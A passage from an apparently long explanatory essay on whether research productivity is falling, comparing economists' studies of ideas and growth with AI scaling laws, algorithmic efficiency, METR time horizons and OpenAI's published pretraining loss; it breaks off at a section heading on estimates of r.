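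Bloom and colleagues answer with the extreme case, in which no product ever improves and all growth comes from adding new products. If research productivity were constant, a fixed number of researchers could expand the range of products by the same percentage every year. In that case, the 23-fold rise in research should have raised growth enormously, but growth fell.

In the late 1990s several economists raised the opposite objection, that the national figures exaggerate the problem. Suppose an economy has 100 products, each with ten researchers and each improving by 2% a year. Decades later it has 400 products, each still with ten researchers and improving by 2% a year. Total research has quadrupled and growth is unchanged, so research productivity for the whole economy has fallen by three quarters, although no team has become less productive.

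The case studies are evidence against this objection. Research on chips grew 18-fold, but transistor counts did not grow any faster. Research on corn also multiplied while yields grew more slowly. Together, the national and single-product data make constant research productivity unlikely, as long as total factor productivity is a reasonable guide to the flow of new ideas.

### Separating ideas from growth

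The strongest challenge is to that condition. Growth depends on how many ideas researchers have and on what the economy does with them, and Bloom and colleagues infer the number of ideas from growth itself. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (2026), by Teresa Fort, Nathan Goldschlag, Jack Liang, Peter Schott and Nikolas Zolas, measures the two steps separately. It uses US Census Bureau records of nearly all private nonfarm American businesses with employees from 1977 to 2021. The records are linked to the businesses' patents, which the paper uses as a measure of ideas.

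The records reproduce the original puzzle. Inflation-adjusted research spending nearly tripled from the late 1970s to the mid-2010s, while growth in sales per worker stayed roughly flat.

Fort and colleagues found that patents per research dollar rose to about 1.5 times their starting level. They adjusted spending for prices instead of wages, which works against their conclusion. If skilled pay outpaced prices by 1% a year, patents per effective researcher roughly doubled.

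More patents might only mean more trivial patents, so the test was repeated with two measures of quality. One counts citations from other firms' patents within five years. The other counts "breakthrough" patents, whose text differs from that of earlier patents but resembles that of later ones. Citations per research dollar rose and then levelled off. Breakthroughs per research dollar surged during the personal computer and internet boom, then fell, but ended above their starting level.

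They also found that a 10% increase in a given firm's research spending was associated with about 2.5% more patents in the late 1970s and nearly 5% more by the mid-2010s. An additional research dollar therefore seems to produce at least as many patents as before.

For the second step, from ideas to growth, they compared each firm's patents with its sales. Faster growth in a firm's stock of patents went with faster growth in sales per worker, and this link became stronger over time. The table divides patenting firms' sales growth over each five-year period into the percentage points that the statistical model attributes to patents, changes in employment and everything else. The parts do not always add up exactly because of rounding.

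| Period | Total sales growth | Patents | Employment | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1977–1982 | −5 | 1 | 9 | −15 |
| 1982–1987 | 12 | 4 | 1 | 8 |
| 1987–1992 | 27 | 2 | 6 | 19 |
| 1992–1997 | 11 | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| 1997–2002 | 15 | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| 2002–2007 | 10 | 3 | −1 | 8 |
| 2007–2012 | −6 | 2 | −5 | −3 |
| 2012–2017 | 6 | 2 | 5 | −1 |

Patents account for slightly more than a quarter of the growth over the 40 years. Fort and colleagues conclude that ideas still produce growth, and that something common to all firms has reduced growth since the early 2000s.

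The last column is less reliable than the patent column. Its peak in 1987–1992 is partly due to a change in the data, because the Census Bureau first covered finance in 1992. There were also two recessions between 1977 and 1982, and the financial crisis fell between 2007 and 2012. When the economists looked at sales per worker, growth unrelated to patents rose until the early 1990s and then fell back to about its starting rate. Since it ended about where it began, its decline cannot explain why three times as much research left growth no faster than before.

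### Returns to the firm and to the economy

A second challenge does not rely on patents. *The Rising Returns to R&D* (Ando, Bessen and Wang, 2025) estimates that the revenue American manufacturers gained from an extra dollar of accumulated research roughly doubled from 1976 to 2018.

They attribute the rise to faster obsolescence. VisiCalc, an early spreadsheet program for personal computers, appeared in 1979 and soon had more than 18 rivals. In 1983 Lotus released a better design, which quickly took the lead. Firms will pay for research that becomes obsolete so quickly only if they expect a high return while it lasts.

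Research can bring a high return to a company but a low one to the economy. When a new spreadsheet takes over an older one's customers, its maker gains all of that revenue, but users gain only the improvement over the old product. Some research only replaces products that rivals have made obsolete, much as some crop research replaces resistance that pests have overcome. Ando and colleagues' finding is therefore consistent with research being profitable for companies while adding less and less to overall growth.

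### Two meanings of "idea"

Fort and colleagues disagree with Bloom and colleagues less than the titles of their papers suggest, because the two groups define ideas differently. Fort's group counts patents. Bloom's group defines an idea as an improvement of a given percentage, so a constant flow of ideas produces constant percentage growth by definition.

When β lies between 0 and 1, as it does for chips, both can be right, because patents per researcher can rise even though steady exponential growth needs more and more researchers.

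The two studies conflict over the economy as a whole. Bloom and colleagues estimate a β of about 3, which implies that each researcher should add less in absolute terms too. But if patents are a good measure of ideas, β for the economy must be below 1.

Fort and colleagues add that the country's total stock of patents has grown at a rising percentage rate. But for research productivity to be constant in Bloom's sense, that rate would have had to rise as fast as research effort. The growth that their model attributes to a firm's own patents did not keep up with research effort either. It fell from four percentage points in 1982–1987 to two in 2012–2017, when research spending was nearly three times its late-1970s level.

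They give several reasons for this. A firm's first patents are a huge percentage increase from a base near zero, so its patent growth must slow later. Successful inventions arrive irregularly. The sales figures cover only American establishments, while many firms that design products in the United States make them elsewhere. The model counts only a firm's own patents, so any benefit those patents bring to other firms ends up in the "everything else" column.

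### What a patent measures over 45 years

Patents are an imperfect measure of ideas because many firms keep inventions secret and many patents are worth almost nothing. These problems would matter little for a trend if the share of inventions that firms patent had stayed the same, but it probably changed.

American patent law changed considerably over the period. In 1982 Congress created a single appeals court for patent cases, which strengthened patent holders' rights. In the 1990s courts made it easier to patent software and business methods, and in 2014 the Supreme Court made it harder again. Some firms also built up large collections of patents to bargain with rivals. Any of these changes could alter the number of patents per invention.

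Fort and colleagues include a separate term for each five-year period, which absorbs changes that affect all firms alike. This keeps those changes from distorting their comparison of firms. But if patents became easier to get while ideas became harder to find, the two changes would partly cancel out in the same term. The term fell clearly in only two of 18 versions of the test, although one of those used research spending, the most direct measure of the input.

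The simple ratio of patents to research dollars has no such protection. It also covers only firms in the government's research survey. Ando and colleagues explain that the survey focused on large manufacturers until 1992, then added smaller firms and other industries. If small firms get more patents per dollar, adding them would raise the ratio even if no firm improved. Among publicly traded companies alone, the ratio ended lower than it began.

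Their best defence is that the link between patents and sales did not weaken, as it should have if patents had become less meaningful. But the link is only a correlation. Firms that are already growing quickly may also patent more, and the study did not try to separate cause from effect here.

### Markets that reward better firms less

If ideas are as plentiful as ever, something else must have kept growth down. The economist Karthik Tadepalli argues in the magazine Asterisk that markets have become worse at rewarding firms with good ideas.

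His argument starts from the fact that a country's productivity is an average over its firms, weighted by their size. Suppose two firms each have half the workers, and one produces $100,000 per worker and the other $150,000. The average is $125,000. If the more productive firm grows to 60% of the workforce, the average rises to $130,000, a gain of 4% without any new ideas. When more productive firms stop increasing their share of workers, the economy loses this source of growth.

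Tadepalli cites Ryan Decker and colleagues, who found that the average American firm's productivity has kept growing at its old rate, while less productive firms gained market share from more productive ones. He also cites Ufuk Akcigit and Sina Ates, who compared possible causes, including taxes, research subsidies and the cost of starting a business. In their model, almost all of the decline comes from lagging firms catching up with leaders less often. They interpret this as knowledge spreading more slowly. Tadepalli points out that the model measures only how often firms catch up, which could change for other reasons.

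*AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, from the Economic Innovation Group, the think tank where Goldschlag works, offers other possible explanations. The workforce has grown more slowly since the 1970s, which reduced the number of new firms. Market leaders are more likely than other firms to have political connections and less likely to innovate. Firms also respond less than they used to when demand for their products rises. According to earlier work by Goldschlag and Alex Tabarrok, federal regulation alone cannot explain the trend.

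Tadepalli's most direct evidence is that a company's stock price now rises less when it wins a patent, although breakthrough patents per research dollar have increased. He reads this as a sign that better inventions earn smaller rewards. But the stock price would also rise less if each patent covered a smaller advance. The stock-price result came from the first version of the Fort study, in 2025. The 2026 version bases its main findings on patent counts, citations and breakthroughs.

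Timing is a more serious problem for the market explanation. The evidence of weaker competition and slower catching up mostly concerns the years since about 1980. By the 1980s, research productivity in the economy had already fallen by a factor of about 24, out of an eventual factor of 41. Weaker markets may explain part of the slow growth since 2000, but they cannot explain most of the longer decline in research productivity.

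They also cannot explain the record of chips. The number of transistors on a chip is a physical count that does not depend on the best chip maker's market share or sales growth. Weaker competition could have made chip companies try less hard, but their research effort rose 18-fold. Crop yields are more open to the objection, because a better seed raises the national average only if farmers buy it. Tadepalli gives this as an example of how good research could leave yields flat.

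### Total factor productivity as a measure of ideas

Growth in total factor productivity reflects new technology, but also workers moving to better firms, the effects of regulation, and errors in measuring output and inputs. Government statisticians struggle to value new products and free online services. Productivity growth may therefore be slow even in a year that produces good ideas.

Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that some measured productivity growth comes from better allocation of resources, but say that reasonable corrections would not change the basic result. The gap is too large for any plausible error to close. If measured productivity growth is now 1% a year, it would have to be 41% for research productivity to match its 1930s level.

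Fort and colleagues make the subtler criticism that the method assumes a fixed relationship between the growth of ideas and the growth of output. If 1% more ideas always produced 0.5% more output, the estimated β would change but the 41-fold fall would not. A changing relationship could account for the whole fall only if the percentage gain in output from each 1% increase in ideas had shrunk 41-fold.

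Measurement matters much more for the exact value of β, which in steady growth is inversely proportional to productivity growth. If true productivity growth is twice the measured rate, β falls from 3.1 to about 1.6. True growth would have to be more than three times the measured rate for β to fall below 1, the range in which patents per researcher can rise while exponential growth becomes harder to sustain.

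Economists can measure the chip industry both ways, which offers a check. Using the faster-rising wage series, Bloom and colleagues estimate a β of 0.2 from transistor counts and 0.3 from the industry's total factor productivity. The comparison is messier in farming, where total factor productivity gives a β of 1.6 for American agriculture, while yields, using the broad count of research, give 3.8 for corn, 2.9 for soybeans, 2.6 for wheat and −1.7 for cotton.

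Bloom and Jones both commented on Fort and colleagues' work. "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?", which Bloom and Jones co-wrote, already partly answers that work, because it defines an idea as a percentage improvement and so makes the number of patents irrelevant. It shows that exponential growth is getting harder. The evidence for this from chips and the whole economy is strong, and the patent evidence does not overturn it. The claim that each researcher now makes fewer discoveries is much weaker.

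### Did harder ideas cause the rising effort?

Even where research productivity clearly fell, the reason is uncertain. Ideas may have become harder to find, so companies needed more researchers to make the same progress. Or companies may have expanded research for other reasons, such as growing markets, until the extra researchers added little. Either would produce steady growth and rising research effort.

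The idea production function with duplicated work includes both possibilities:

research productivity = α × A^(−β) × S^(λ−1)

The term A^(−β) falls as technology advances, and the term S^(λ−1) falls as research effort grows if λ is below 1. Records of steady growth determine only the ratio of λ to β, so they cannot separate the two effects.

Setting λ to 1 and β to 0.2 fits the actual history as well as setting λ to 0.1 and β to 0.02, but the two versions imply very different outcomes had there been less research. If chip research had stayed at its 1971 level until 2014, transistor counts would have risen about 1,000-fold in the first version and about 500,000-fold in the second, instead of the actual three million-fold. The extra research was therefore essential in the first version but added only about three doublings in the second.

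A λ of 0.1 is extreme, but the available evidence does not establish that λ is close to 1. Among the firms that Fort and colleagues studied, doubling research spending was associated with 20% to 40% more patents. These figures come from single firms and are not causal estimates, so they cannot simply replace λ for a whole industry. Fort and colleagues also criticise the usual way of estimating β, because researchers can choose a different value for each industry and period to match any record exactly.

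Economic reasoning suggests that ideas becoming harder to find cannot fully explain the rise in research. In the model that Ando and colleagues use, a firm keeps adding research until the return on the last dollar equals its cost. If ideas became harder to find and nothing else changed, firms would do less research. American companies did much more, so something else must have encouraged them, such as larger markets or lower interest rates and taxes on research. For chips, it was probably soaring demand for computing.

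Other evidence does suggest that ideas have become harder to find. The economist Benjamin Jones found that inventors now win their first patent at a later age and work in larger teams, which suggests that they have more to learn before they can contribute anything new. Extra spending alone would not obviously delay an inventor's first patent. Lorenz Ekerdt and Kai-Jie Wu offer another explanation for falling research productivity: as research expanded, it drew in people with less talent for it. They argue that the resulting fall is temporary and should end once the share of workers in research stops rising.

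To separate these explanations, economists would need cases where research effort changed for reasons unrelated to the opportunities in a field. The long records don't include such cases. Research on chips, drugs and most crops rose almost throughout, and the recent cuts to public farm research came while private research was growing. Some economists have studied government research grants by comparing firms or places that received more money with similar ones that received less. These comparisons can show what an extra dollar of research funding produces at one time, but economists would need comparable estimates from several decades to tell whether ideas have become harder to find.

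## AI training: what more computing power buys

AI developers can train two models of the same design, one with ten times as much computing power as the other, and compare the results, which economists who study chips or crops cannot do with their subjects. Researchers have summarised such experiments in scaling laws, which are fitted curves that relate a model's error to the resources used to train it. Toby Ord's argument against scaling and the companies' argument for it both rely on these curves.

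### How a scaling law works

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict an enormous amount of text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the correct token slightly more probable.

Developers score the model on text it has not seen, using a calculation that Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. At each position in the text, they take the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The average over all tokens is the loss. A probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69, 10% gives 2.3 and 1% gives 4.6. A model that was certain of every right token would have a loss of zero.

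Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained many models with up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens from web pages. They found that when a developer divides a computing budget well between a larger model and more text, the loss follows a simple formula:

loss = (C₀ / C)^0.05

C is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training, and C₀ is a constant that depends on the text and on how the developer splits it into tokens. Multiplying compute by a given factor always cuts the loss by the same percentage. The table applies the formula.

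| Increase in training compute | Fall in loss |
|---|---|
| 2-fold | 3% |
| 10-fold | 11% |
| 70-fold | 19% |
| 1,000-fold | 29% |
| 1,000,000-fold | 50% |

The exponent is small partly because extra compute is divided between a larger model and more training text. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so compute is proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens. A developer who doubles compute and splits the increase evenly gets a model only 1.4 times as large, trained on 1.4 times as much text. In the 2020 experiments, the loss fell with an exponent of 0.076 for model size alone and 0.095 for data alone, both larger than the 0.05 for compute.

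Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of the curve flattening at the largest sizes they tried, but noted that it must flatten before the loss reaches zero. Later versions add a floor, as Lu explains:

loss = floor + K × C^(−κ)

Researchers fit the constants K and κ to the data. The floor is the unpredictability of the text itself. For example, if a document records coin tosses, even a perfect model has an average loss of 0.69 on the results.

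According to *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), the scaling law became influential despite its small exponent of 0.05 because it held over many orders of magnitude. Developers could therefore train small, cheap models and predict how well a very expensive one would do. The exponent held up in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which estimated from a larger set of models that the loss falls roughly as compute to the power of −1/20.

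### Ord's argument

In an essay for Forethought, Ord accepts that the law is smooth and long-lasting, but calls it proof of "poor but predictable scaling". He argues that the charts published in 2020 hide how poor the scaling is. Both axes are logarithmic, and the drawing software cropped each chart so that the line runs from corner to corner, which means a reader learns nothing from its steepness. On the compute chart, the loss halves from 6 to 3 while compute rises a millionfold.

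He then turns the formula round. If accuracy means one divided by the loss, accuracy grows with compute to the power of 1/20, and the compute needed for a given accuracy is:

compute = constant × accuracy^20

Doubling accuracy takes 2^20, or about a million, times as much compute. The corresponding exponent is about 11 for data and 13 for model size. These requirements grow as a power of accuracy, more slowly than the exponential growth of compute with exam scores that Ord found in OpenAI's o1 chart. Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if the resources it needs grow as a power of its size, but the powers they have in mind rarely exceed three.

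The computing power used to train OpenAI's models rose from about 4 × 10²¹ operations for GPT-2 to 3 × 10²³ for GPT-3 and 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4, or about 70-fold each time. People noticed a clear improvement at each step. Ord argues that anyone would expect a noticeable improvement from 70 times the resources, and that in other fields a method that kept needing such increases would look like a failure.

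He considers the newer scaling law from Google DeepMind, the "Chinchilla" study of 2022, even worse, because its curve bends away from a straight line and each further cut in loss takes more compute than a power law predicts. The curve bends because total loss cannot fall below the floor, however much compute a developer adds. The part above the floor still follows a power law. With the exponent of 0.063 that Lu uses, halving that part takes about 60,000 times as much compute, which is much less than a million times but still a very large increase.

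Ord nevertheless thinks the companies were right to be impressed by the scaling laws, because there was so much room to increase spending. A large company could afford a model thousands of times more expensive than any earlier one, and the possible prize was a system that could do more than half of all human work. Income may also rise much faster than accuracy. If income rose faster than compute, each extra dollar spent would earn more than the last, which would explain why a few companies each invest as much as they can. Profits from one model could then pay for the next until electricity, chip factories or data ran short.

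His argument shows that accuracy, as he defines it, increases very little with more compute. Whether scaling is a bad investment also depends on how valuable small gains in accuracy are, which the scaling laws do not measure.

### Better algorithms

Developers also find ways to reach the same loss with less compute. Ord cites Epoch AI's estimates, from around the start of 2025, that training compute grew fourfold a year while better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result to a third each year. Together they raised "effective compute" about 12-fold a year, with algorithms supplying about 40% of the gain. He objects that a better algorithm reduces the compute needed at every point on the curve without changing its slope, so halving the loss still takes a million times more compute than the developer has now.

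Experiments mostly support him, but the slope may not be entirely fixed. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (Ferbach, Paquette and colleagues, 2026) compared optimizers, the procedures that adjust a model's parameters during training. The standard optimizer needed up to 1.4 times as much compute as the paper's new optimizer to reach the same loss, and the new one's advantage persisted or increased as models grew from 45 million to 2.6 billion parameters. The gains from other new optimizers shrank with model size.

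An advantage that grows with size changes the slope slightly. If it grew from nothing to 1.4-fold over a thousandfold increase in compute, and kept growing at that rate, the exponent would rise from 0.050 to about 0.052. Halving the loss would then take about 550,000 times as much compute, instead of a million times as much. The trend may not continue in frontier models, which are far larger than the ones in this experiment.

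Even with a fixed slope, tripling efficiency every year helps as much as tripling compute every year. Under the 2020 formula, compute growing fourfold a year halves the loss in ten years. Adding algorithmic gains raises the growth to 12-fold a year, which halves the loss in between five and six years. Efficiency gains are central to Lu's argument. He says the formula measures only an abstract quantity of computation, not the time, electricity and hardware it takes, so progress can continue as long as engineers keep reducing those.

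Lu cites Stanford's AI Index, which found that running a model with GPT-3.5's exam performance became more than 280 times cheaper between late 2022 and late 2024. Over the same period, the newest models became more expensive to train. Efficiency therefore appears to be rising when measured by the price of repeating an old level of performance, but falling when measured by the cost of reaching a new one.

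### Loss is already a logarithm

Ord's accuracy measure, one divided by the loss, is only one of several reasonable choices. The loss is an average of logarithms, so undoing the logarithm gives the typical probability (the geometric mean) that the model assigned to the right token. This probability is 0.25% at a loss of 6 and about 5% at a loss of 3. By this measure, the same millionfold increase in compute that doubled Ord's accuracy made the right token 20 times as probable.

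Small changes in loss also compound over a long text. If the loss falls by 0.1, the model gives the right token about 10% more probability on average, so a passage of 100 tokens becomes e^10, or about 22,000, times as probable. This figure is no better a measure of usefulness than Ord's, because people don't buy a model for the probability it gives to a passage. But the two figures differ enormously, which is a reason to look for a measure outside the formula.

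Lower loss usually brings greater ability. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that models with the same loss have similar abilities across many tasks, even if they differ in size or design, provided they were trained on the same mix of text. The relationship varies greatly from task to task and sometimes reverses, so a small fall in loss may bring a large gain on one task and none on another. Loss is a weaker guide to ability when comparing models from different developers, because each developer uses its own text and methods. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites several studies that found only a weak link between loss and test scores, and notes that models trained with similar amounts of compute differ greatly on reasoning and specialist questions.

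### Test scores that run out of room

Critics often use test scores instead. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) argues that AI research is running into diminishing returns. He compares annual spending, which rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion, with yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects from law to physics. Those gains fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 points in 2025.

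The two gains look much more alike when measured by the share of errors they remove. GPT-3 scored about 44% on this exam in 2020, and a gain of 16.1 points from there would remove 29% of its errors. A gain of 3.6 points from 88% removes 30%. The shrinking gains are therefore compatible with steady progress. Some of the exam's official answers are also wrong, so even a perfect model would score below 100%. The spending figures come mostly from firms that track investment in AI companies, and that investment pays for much besides better models.

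El Louadi also plots a smooth decline in loss and cites its lack of acceleration as evidence that AI systems are not improving themselves. He calculated the curve from the growth of compute and the 2020 scaling law, so it could not have shown an acceleration even if there had been one.

His conclusion that progress depends on growing inputs follows from the scaling laws, even without the exam scores. When models approach the maximum score on an exam, developers can replace it with a harder one, but points on the two exams are not comparable.

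### The length of tasks

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses a measure with no upper limit. It times skilled people on software and research tasks, gives the same tasks to AI models, and estimates each model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes with a 50% success rate. Tadepalli (2026) reports in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that the time horizon of the best models has doubled every four to seven months.

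On this measure, the returns to compute look excellent. Training compute grows fourfold a year, doubling every six months, so each doubling has gone with 0.9 to 1.5 doublings of the time horizon. But algorithms have also improved, by an estimated threefold a year. Combining the two, effective compute grows 12-fold a year, doubling every 3.3 months, so each of its doublings has gone with only 0.5 to 0.8 doublings of the horizon. The threefold estimate is uncertain, and Tadepalli notes that estimates of such gains differ by a factor of ten.

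The next table gives the change that goes with one doubling of compute on each measure. The first four rows apply the 2020 formula.

| Measure | Change with one doubling of compute |
|---|---|
| Loss | falls 3.4% |
| Ord's accuracy (one divided by the loss) | rises 3.5% |
| Typical probability of the right token, from a loss of 3 | rises 11% |
| Typical probability of the right token, from a loss of 1 | rises 3.5% |
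| Time horizon, counting training compute only | rises 80 to 180% |
| Time horizon, counting better algorithms as extra compute | rises 40 to 80% |

The time horizon is measured in a unit that means something outside the test, but equal multiples of time may not be equally hard to achieve. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) re-analysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for the models. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. As a result, the early trend looked faster than the underlying improvement.

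Even so, the doubling time seems fairly secure. ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for errors in the human completion times in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons were much less certain, since a consistent error in the human times could make them 2.3 times too long or too short. The analysis could not test whether METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people, which would distort the doubling time as well. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (November 2026) added in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the models' abilities were becoming harder to measure.

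A larger problem for the calculation is that the gains may not come from training compute. Since 2024 developers have relied heavily on reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model attempts problems and the training program rewards the attempts that succeed. This produced reasoning models, which write out their working at length before answering and so use more compute on each question.

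This stage can improve a model greatly without changing its pretraining loss. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with its reasoning model o3. Their pretraining losses were about the same, but GPT-4o scored 127 on an index of capabilities and o3 scored 149.

Epoch AI compiles an index of AI performance from many benchmarks. The best score on the index rose almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before, and the speedup began at about the time reasoning models appeared. Epoch AI also analyzed four related measures and found that reasoning models made a one-off jump and improved two to three times as fast as other models. One of the four, based on a coding test that allows only five attempts, showed no acceleration.

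The blogger nostalgebraist split the index by company in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025, and both rates then held steady. This suggests that each company sped up once, when it began large-scale reinforcement learning, rather than accelerating repeatedly.

Growth in the time horizon also sped up in 2024. The trend combines the effects of larger training runs, better algorithms, reinforcement learning and more compute per answer, so it cannot show what any one of them would have achieved alone. The apparent return of about one doubling of the time horizon per doubling of computing power applies to all four combined.

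### What the extra compute costs

Higher spending accounts for roughly 70% of the growth in the computing power of AI chips sold from early 2023 to late 2025, and better chips account for the rest. Epoch AI's estimates of chip sales imply that spending grew about 2.7-fold a year over that period, while performance per dollar grew by 49% a year. Together, these rates imply that the computing power bought each quarter grew about fourfold a year, similar to Epoch AI's estimate for the largest training runs.

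ECMWF, the European weather centre, took about four decades to triple what it paid for a supercomputer, whereas AI spending has roughly tripled in a single year.

Training costs have risen at a similar rate. If training compute grows fourfold a year and performance per dollar grows 49%, the cost of the largest training run grows 2.7-fold a year. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that this cost had actually grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016. At 2.7-fold a year, the cost of the largest run would rise from $100 million to about $2 billion in three years. Revenue has to grow as fast, or investors have to cover the difference.

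These averages don't show that growth has slowed. According to Nvidia's filings, its data-centre sales in the quarter that ended in January 2024 were about five times the previous year's level. A year later, they were a little under twice the previous year's level. That was still fast growth for almost any industry, but the extreme growth of 2023 came from a small base. If spending stopped growing and only chips improved, compute would grow by 49% a year, and under the 2020 formula, halving the loss would take about 35 years instead of ten. A later section discusses when spending might stop growing.

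### OpenAI's record of its own loss

For several years the companies published little about their pretraining. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), published the loss of the company's main models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. OpenAI measured the loss, also called log-perplexity, on a fixed set of its own code that it kept out of training.

GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, had a loss of about 0.99, and GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91. The model that began to produce major new results in mathematics had a loss of about 0.76, and Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. The loss fell by only 23% between GPT-3.5 and the model that can do original mathematics. In Ord's terms, accuracy rose by 30%, which would be a small gain if accuracy were the goal. The companies did not need to halve the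 loss, so the millionfold figure, although correct, greatly overstates the increase in computing power that large gains in ability have required so far.

Those gains did not come from lower loss alone. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss, though they came out almost three years apart. It concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from later stages of training, apart from one larger model, GPT-4.5. On Epoch AI's index, OpenAI's score rose from 147 with o3 in April 2025 to 155 with GPT-5.2 Pro in December, while its models' loss barely changed.

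The loss then began to fall quickly. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two connected straight lines to OpenAI's data for METR. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. According to the Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026), METR puts the ratio between four and ten, depending on how one fits the trend.

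Under the scaling law, at a loss of about 0.9 and with an exponent of 0.05, a 1.6-fold increase in effective compute would lower the loss by 0.022. Lowering it by 0.156 would take about a 45-fold increase. The industry's effective compute grows 12-fold a year, which is far more than the first increase and far less than the second. These conversions are rough because the exponent comes from web text and much smaller models.

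Over the whole period since GPT-4, however, OpenAI's loss has fallen more slowly than the growth in the industry's effective compute would suggest, by either of two estimates. The fall from 0.91 for GPT-4 to 0.76 about three and a half years later corresponds to a 37-fold increase in effective compute, or about 2.8-fold a year. If instead 0.5 of the loss is an unavoidable floor and the rest follows Lu's exponent of 0.063, the increase is about 1,400-fold, or eightfold a year.

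### What could explain the acceleration

That arithmetic fits the explanation by the LessWrong user gw (2026) in *gw's Shortform*. OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years, while its researchers kept finding improvements and the company kept acquiring chips. When it solved the problem, it benefited from all of these gains at once. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described the model it finished in about March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The next major model came five or six months later, which is long enough for another large training run of three or four months. On this account, the acceleration comes from accumulated improvements and spare chips, and should fade once OpenAI has used them up.

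Anthropic's record supports this account. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 scaling study, published the company's loss curve on 4 December 2026 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Techkoll reports that, according to METR, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's, partly because it had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. A company with no backlog should show a smaller jump. The two companies measure loss on different data, so the comparison is only suggestive.

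The choice of data could also have exaggerated the change. OpenAI's test set is small, and Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve may be an artefact of measurement. The test set also consists of code, so if OpenAI put more code into its training text in 2026, loss would fall faster on code than on text in general.

Another possible distortion is OpenAI's switch to a larger vocabulary of tokens with GPT-4o in 2024. Each new token covers more text on average and is therefore harder to predict, so a better model can appear no better than its predecessor. If OpenAI did not correct for the switch, some of the flat stretch before 2026 is not real, and the true acceleration is smaller. But the switch alone cannot explain a fall that began two years later.

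Another possibility is that AI systems have begun to speed up the research that improves them. Pachocki thinks a burst of advances in pretraining, like the recent one in mathematics, could come as soon as 2027. If AI assistance already explained the acceleration of 2026, Anthropic should have gained as much from it as OpenAI, since their models are about equally capable. Anthropic's acceleration was less distinct, which is some evidence against this explanation, though AI may help researchers more at some companies than at others.

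The capability indexes show no matching break in 2026, Techkoll reports, citing a METR research note of 5 December. The note offers a tentative explanation. Models also differ in how well they use extra output, such as the long working of a reasoning model, and improving at this can raise test scores while the pretraining loss hardly changes. OpenAI may have gained mostly from such improvement before 2026 and mostly from pretraining since, which would produce a steady rise in the overall index. If so, the sharp bend in the loss reflects a change in the source of OpenAI's progress more than a change in its total speed.

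The 2026 acceleration in OpenAI's chart is evidence that pretraining has not stalled. But the chart plots the loss against the date, so it cannot show whether the company got more from each unit of compute that year or used much more compute. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis.

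## AI research: are new methods getting harder to find?

Better algorithms account for much of the growth in AI's effective compute. Like better seeds and transistors, they come from research, so the economists' method can be used to test whether they are getting harder to find. Unlike crops and drugs, AI systems now do some of the research that improves them, which adds a complication.

### Measuring better algorithms

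Researchers usually fix a level of performance and track how much compute developers need to reach it. If a new method reaches the same score with half the compute, algorithmic efficiency has doubled. Among the estimates Tadepalli collects, the compute needed for a given score on ImageNet, a photo-labelling test, halved about every nine months (95% interval 4 to 25 months). For language models, it halved every 8.4 months between 2012 and 2023 (4.5 to 14.3 months). *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses the loss of OpenAI's GPT-2 as the fixed level and estimates that algorithmic efficiency rose 700-fold from 2019 to 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year.

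These estimates agree closely, but other methods give very different answers. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate of about sixfold a year that combines many tests. At the low end, Hans Gundlach and colleagues retrained older kinds of model with and without particular innovations. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, but a factor of 2,700 came from changes whose benefit depends on scale. The remaining factor of 2.6 over eleven years is equivalent to 9% a year.

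The benefit of some new methods depends on scale. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, saves a great deal of compute in a large model but little in a small one, so it would have produced much less progress if developers had not also been buying more chips. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) warn in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that estimates from a period of fast-growing compute may therefore count gains that compute made possible as the result of research.

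### Estimates of r

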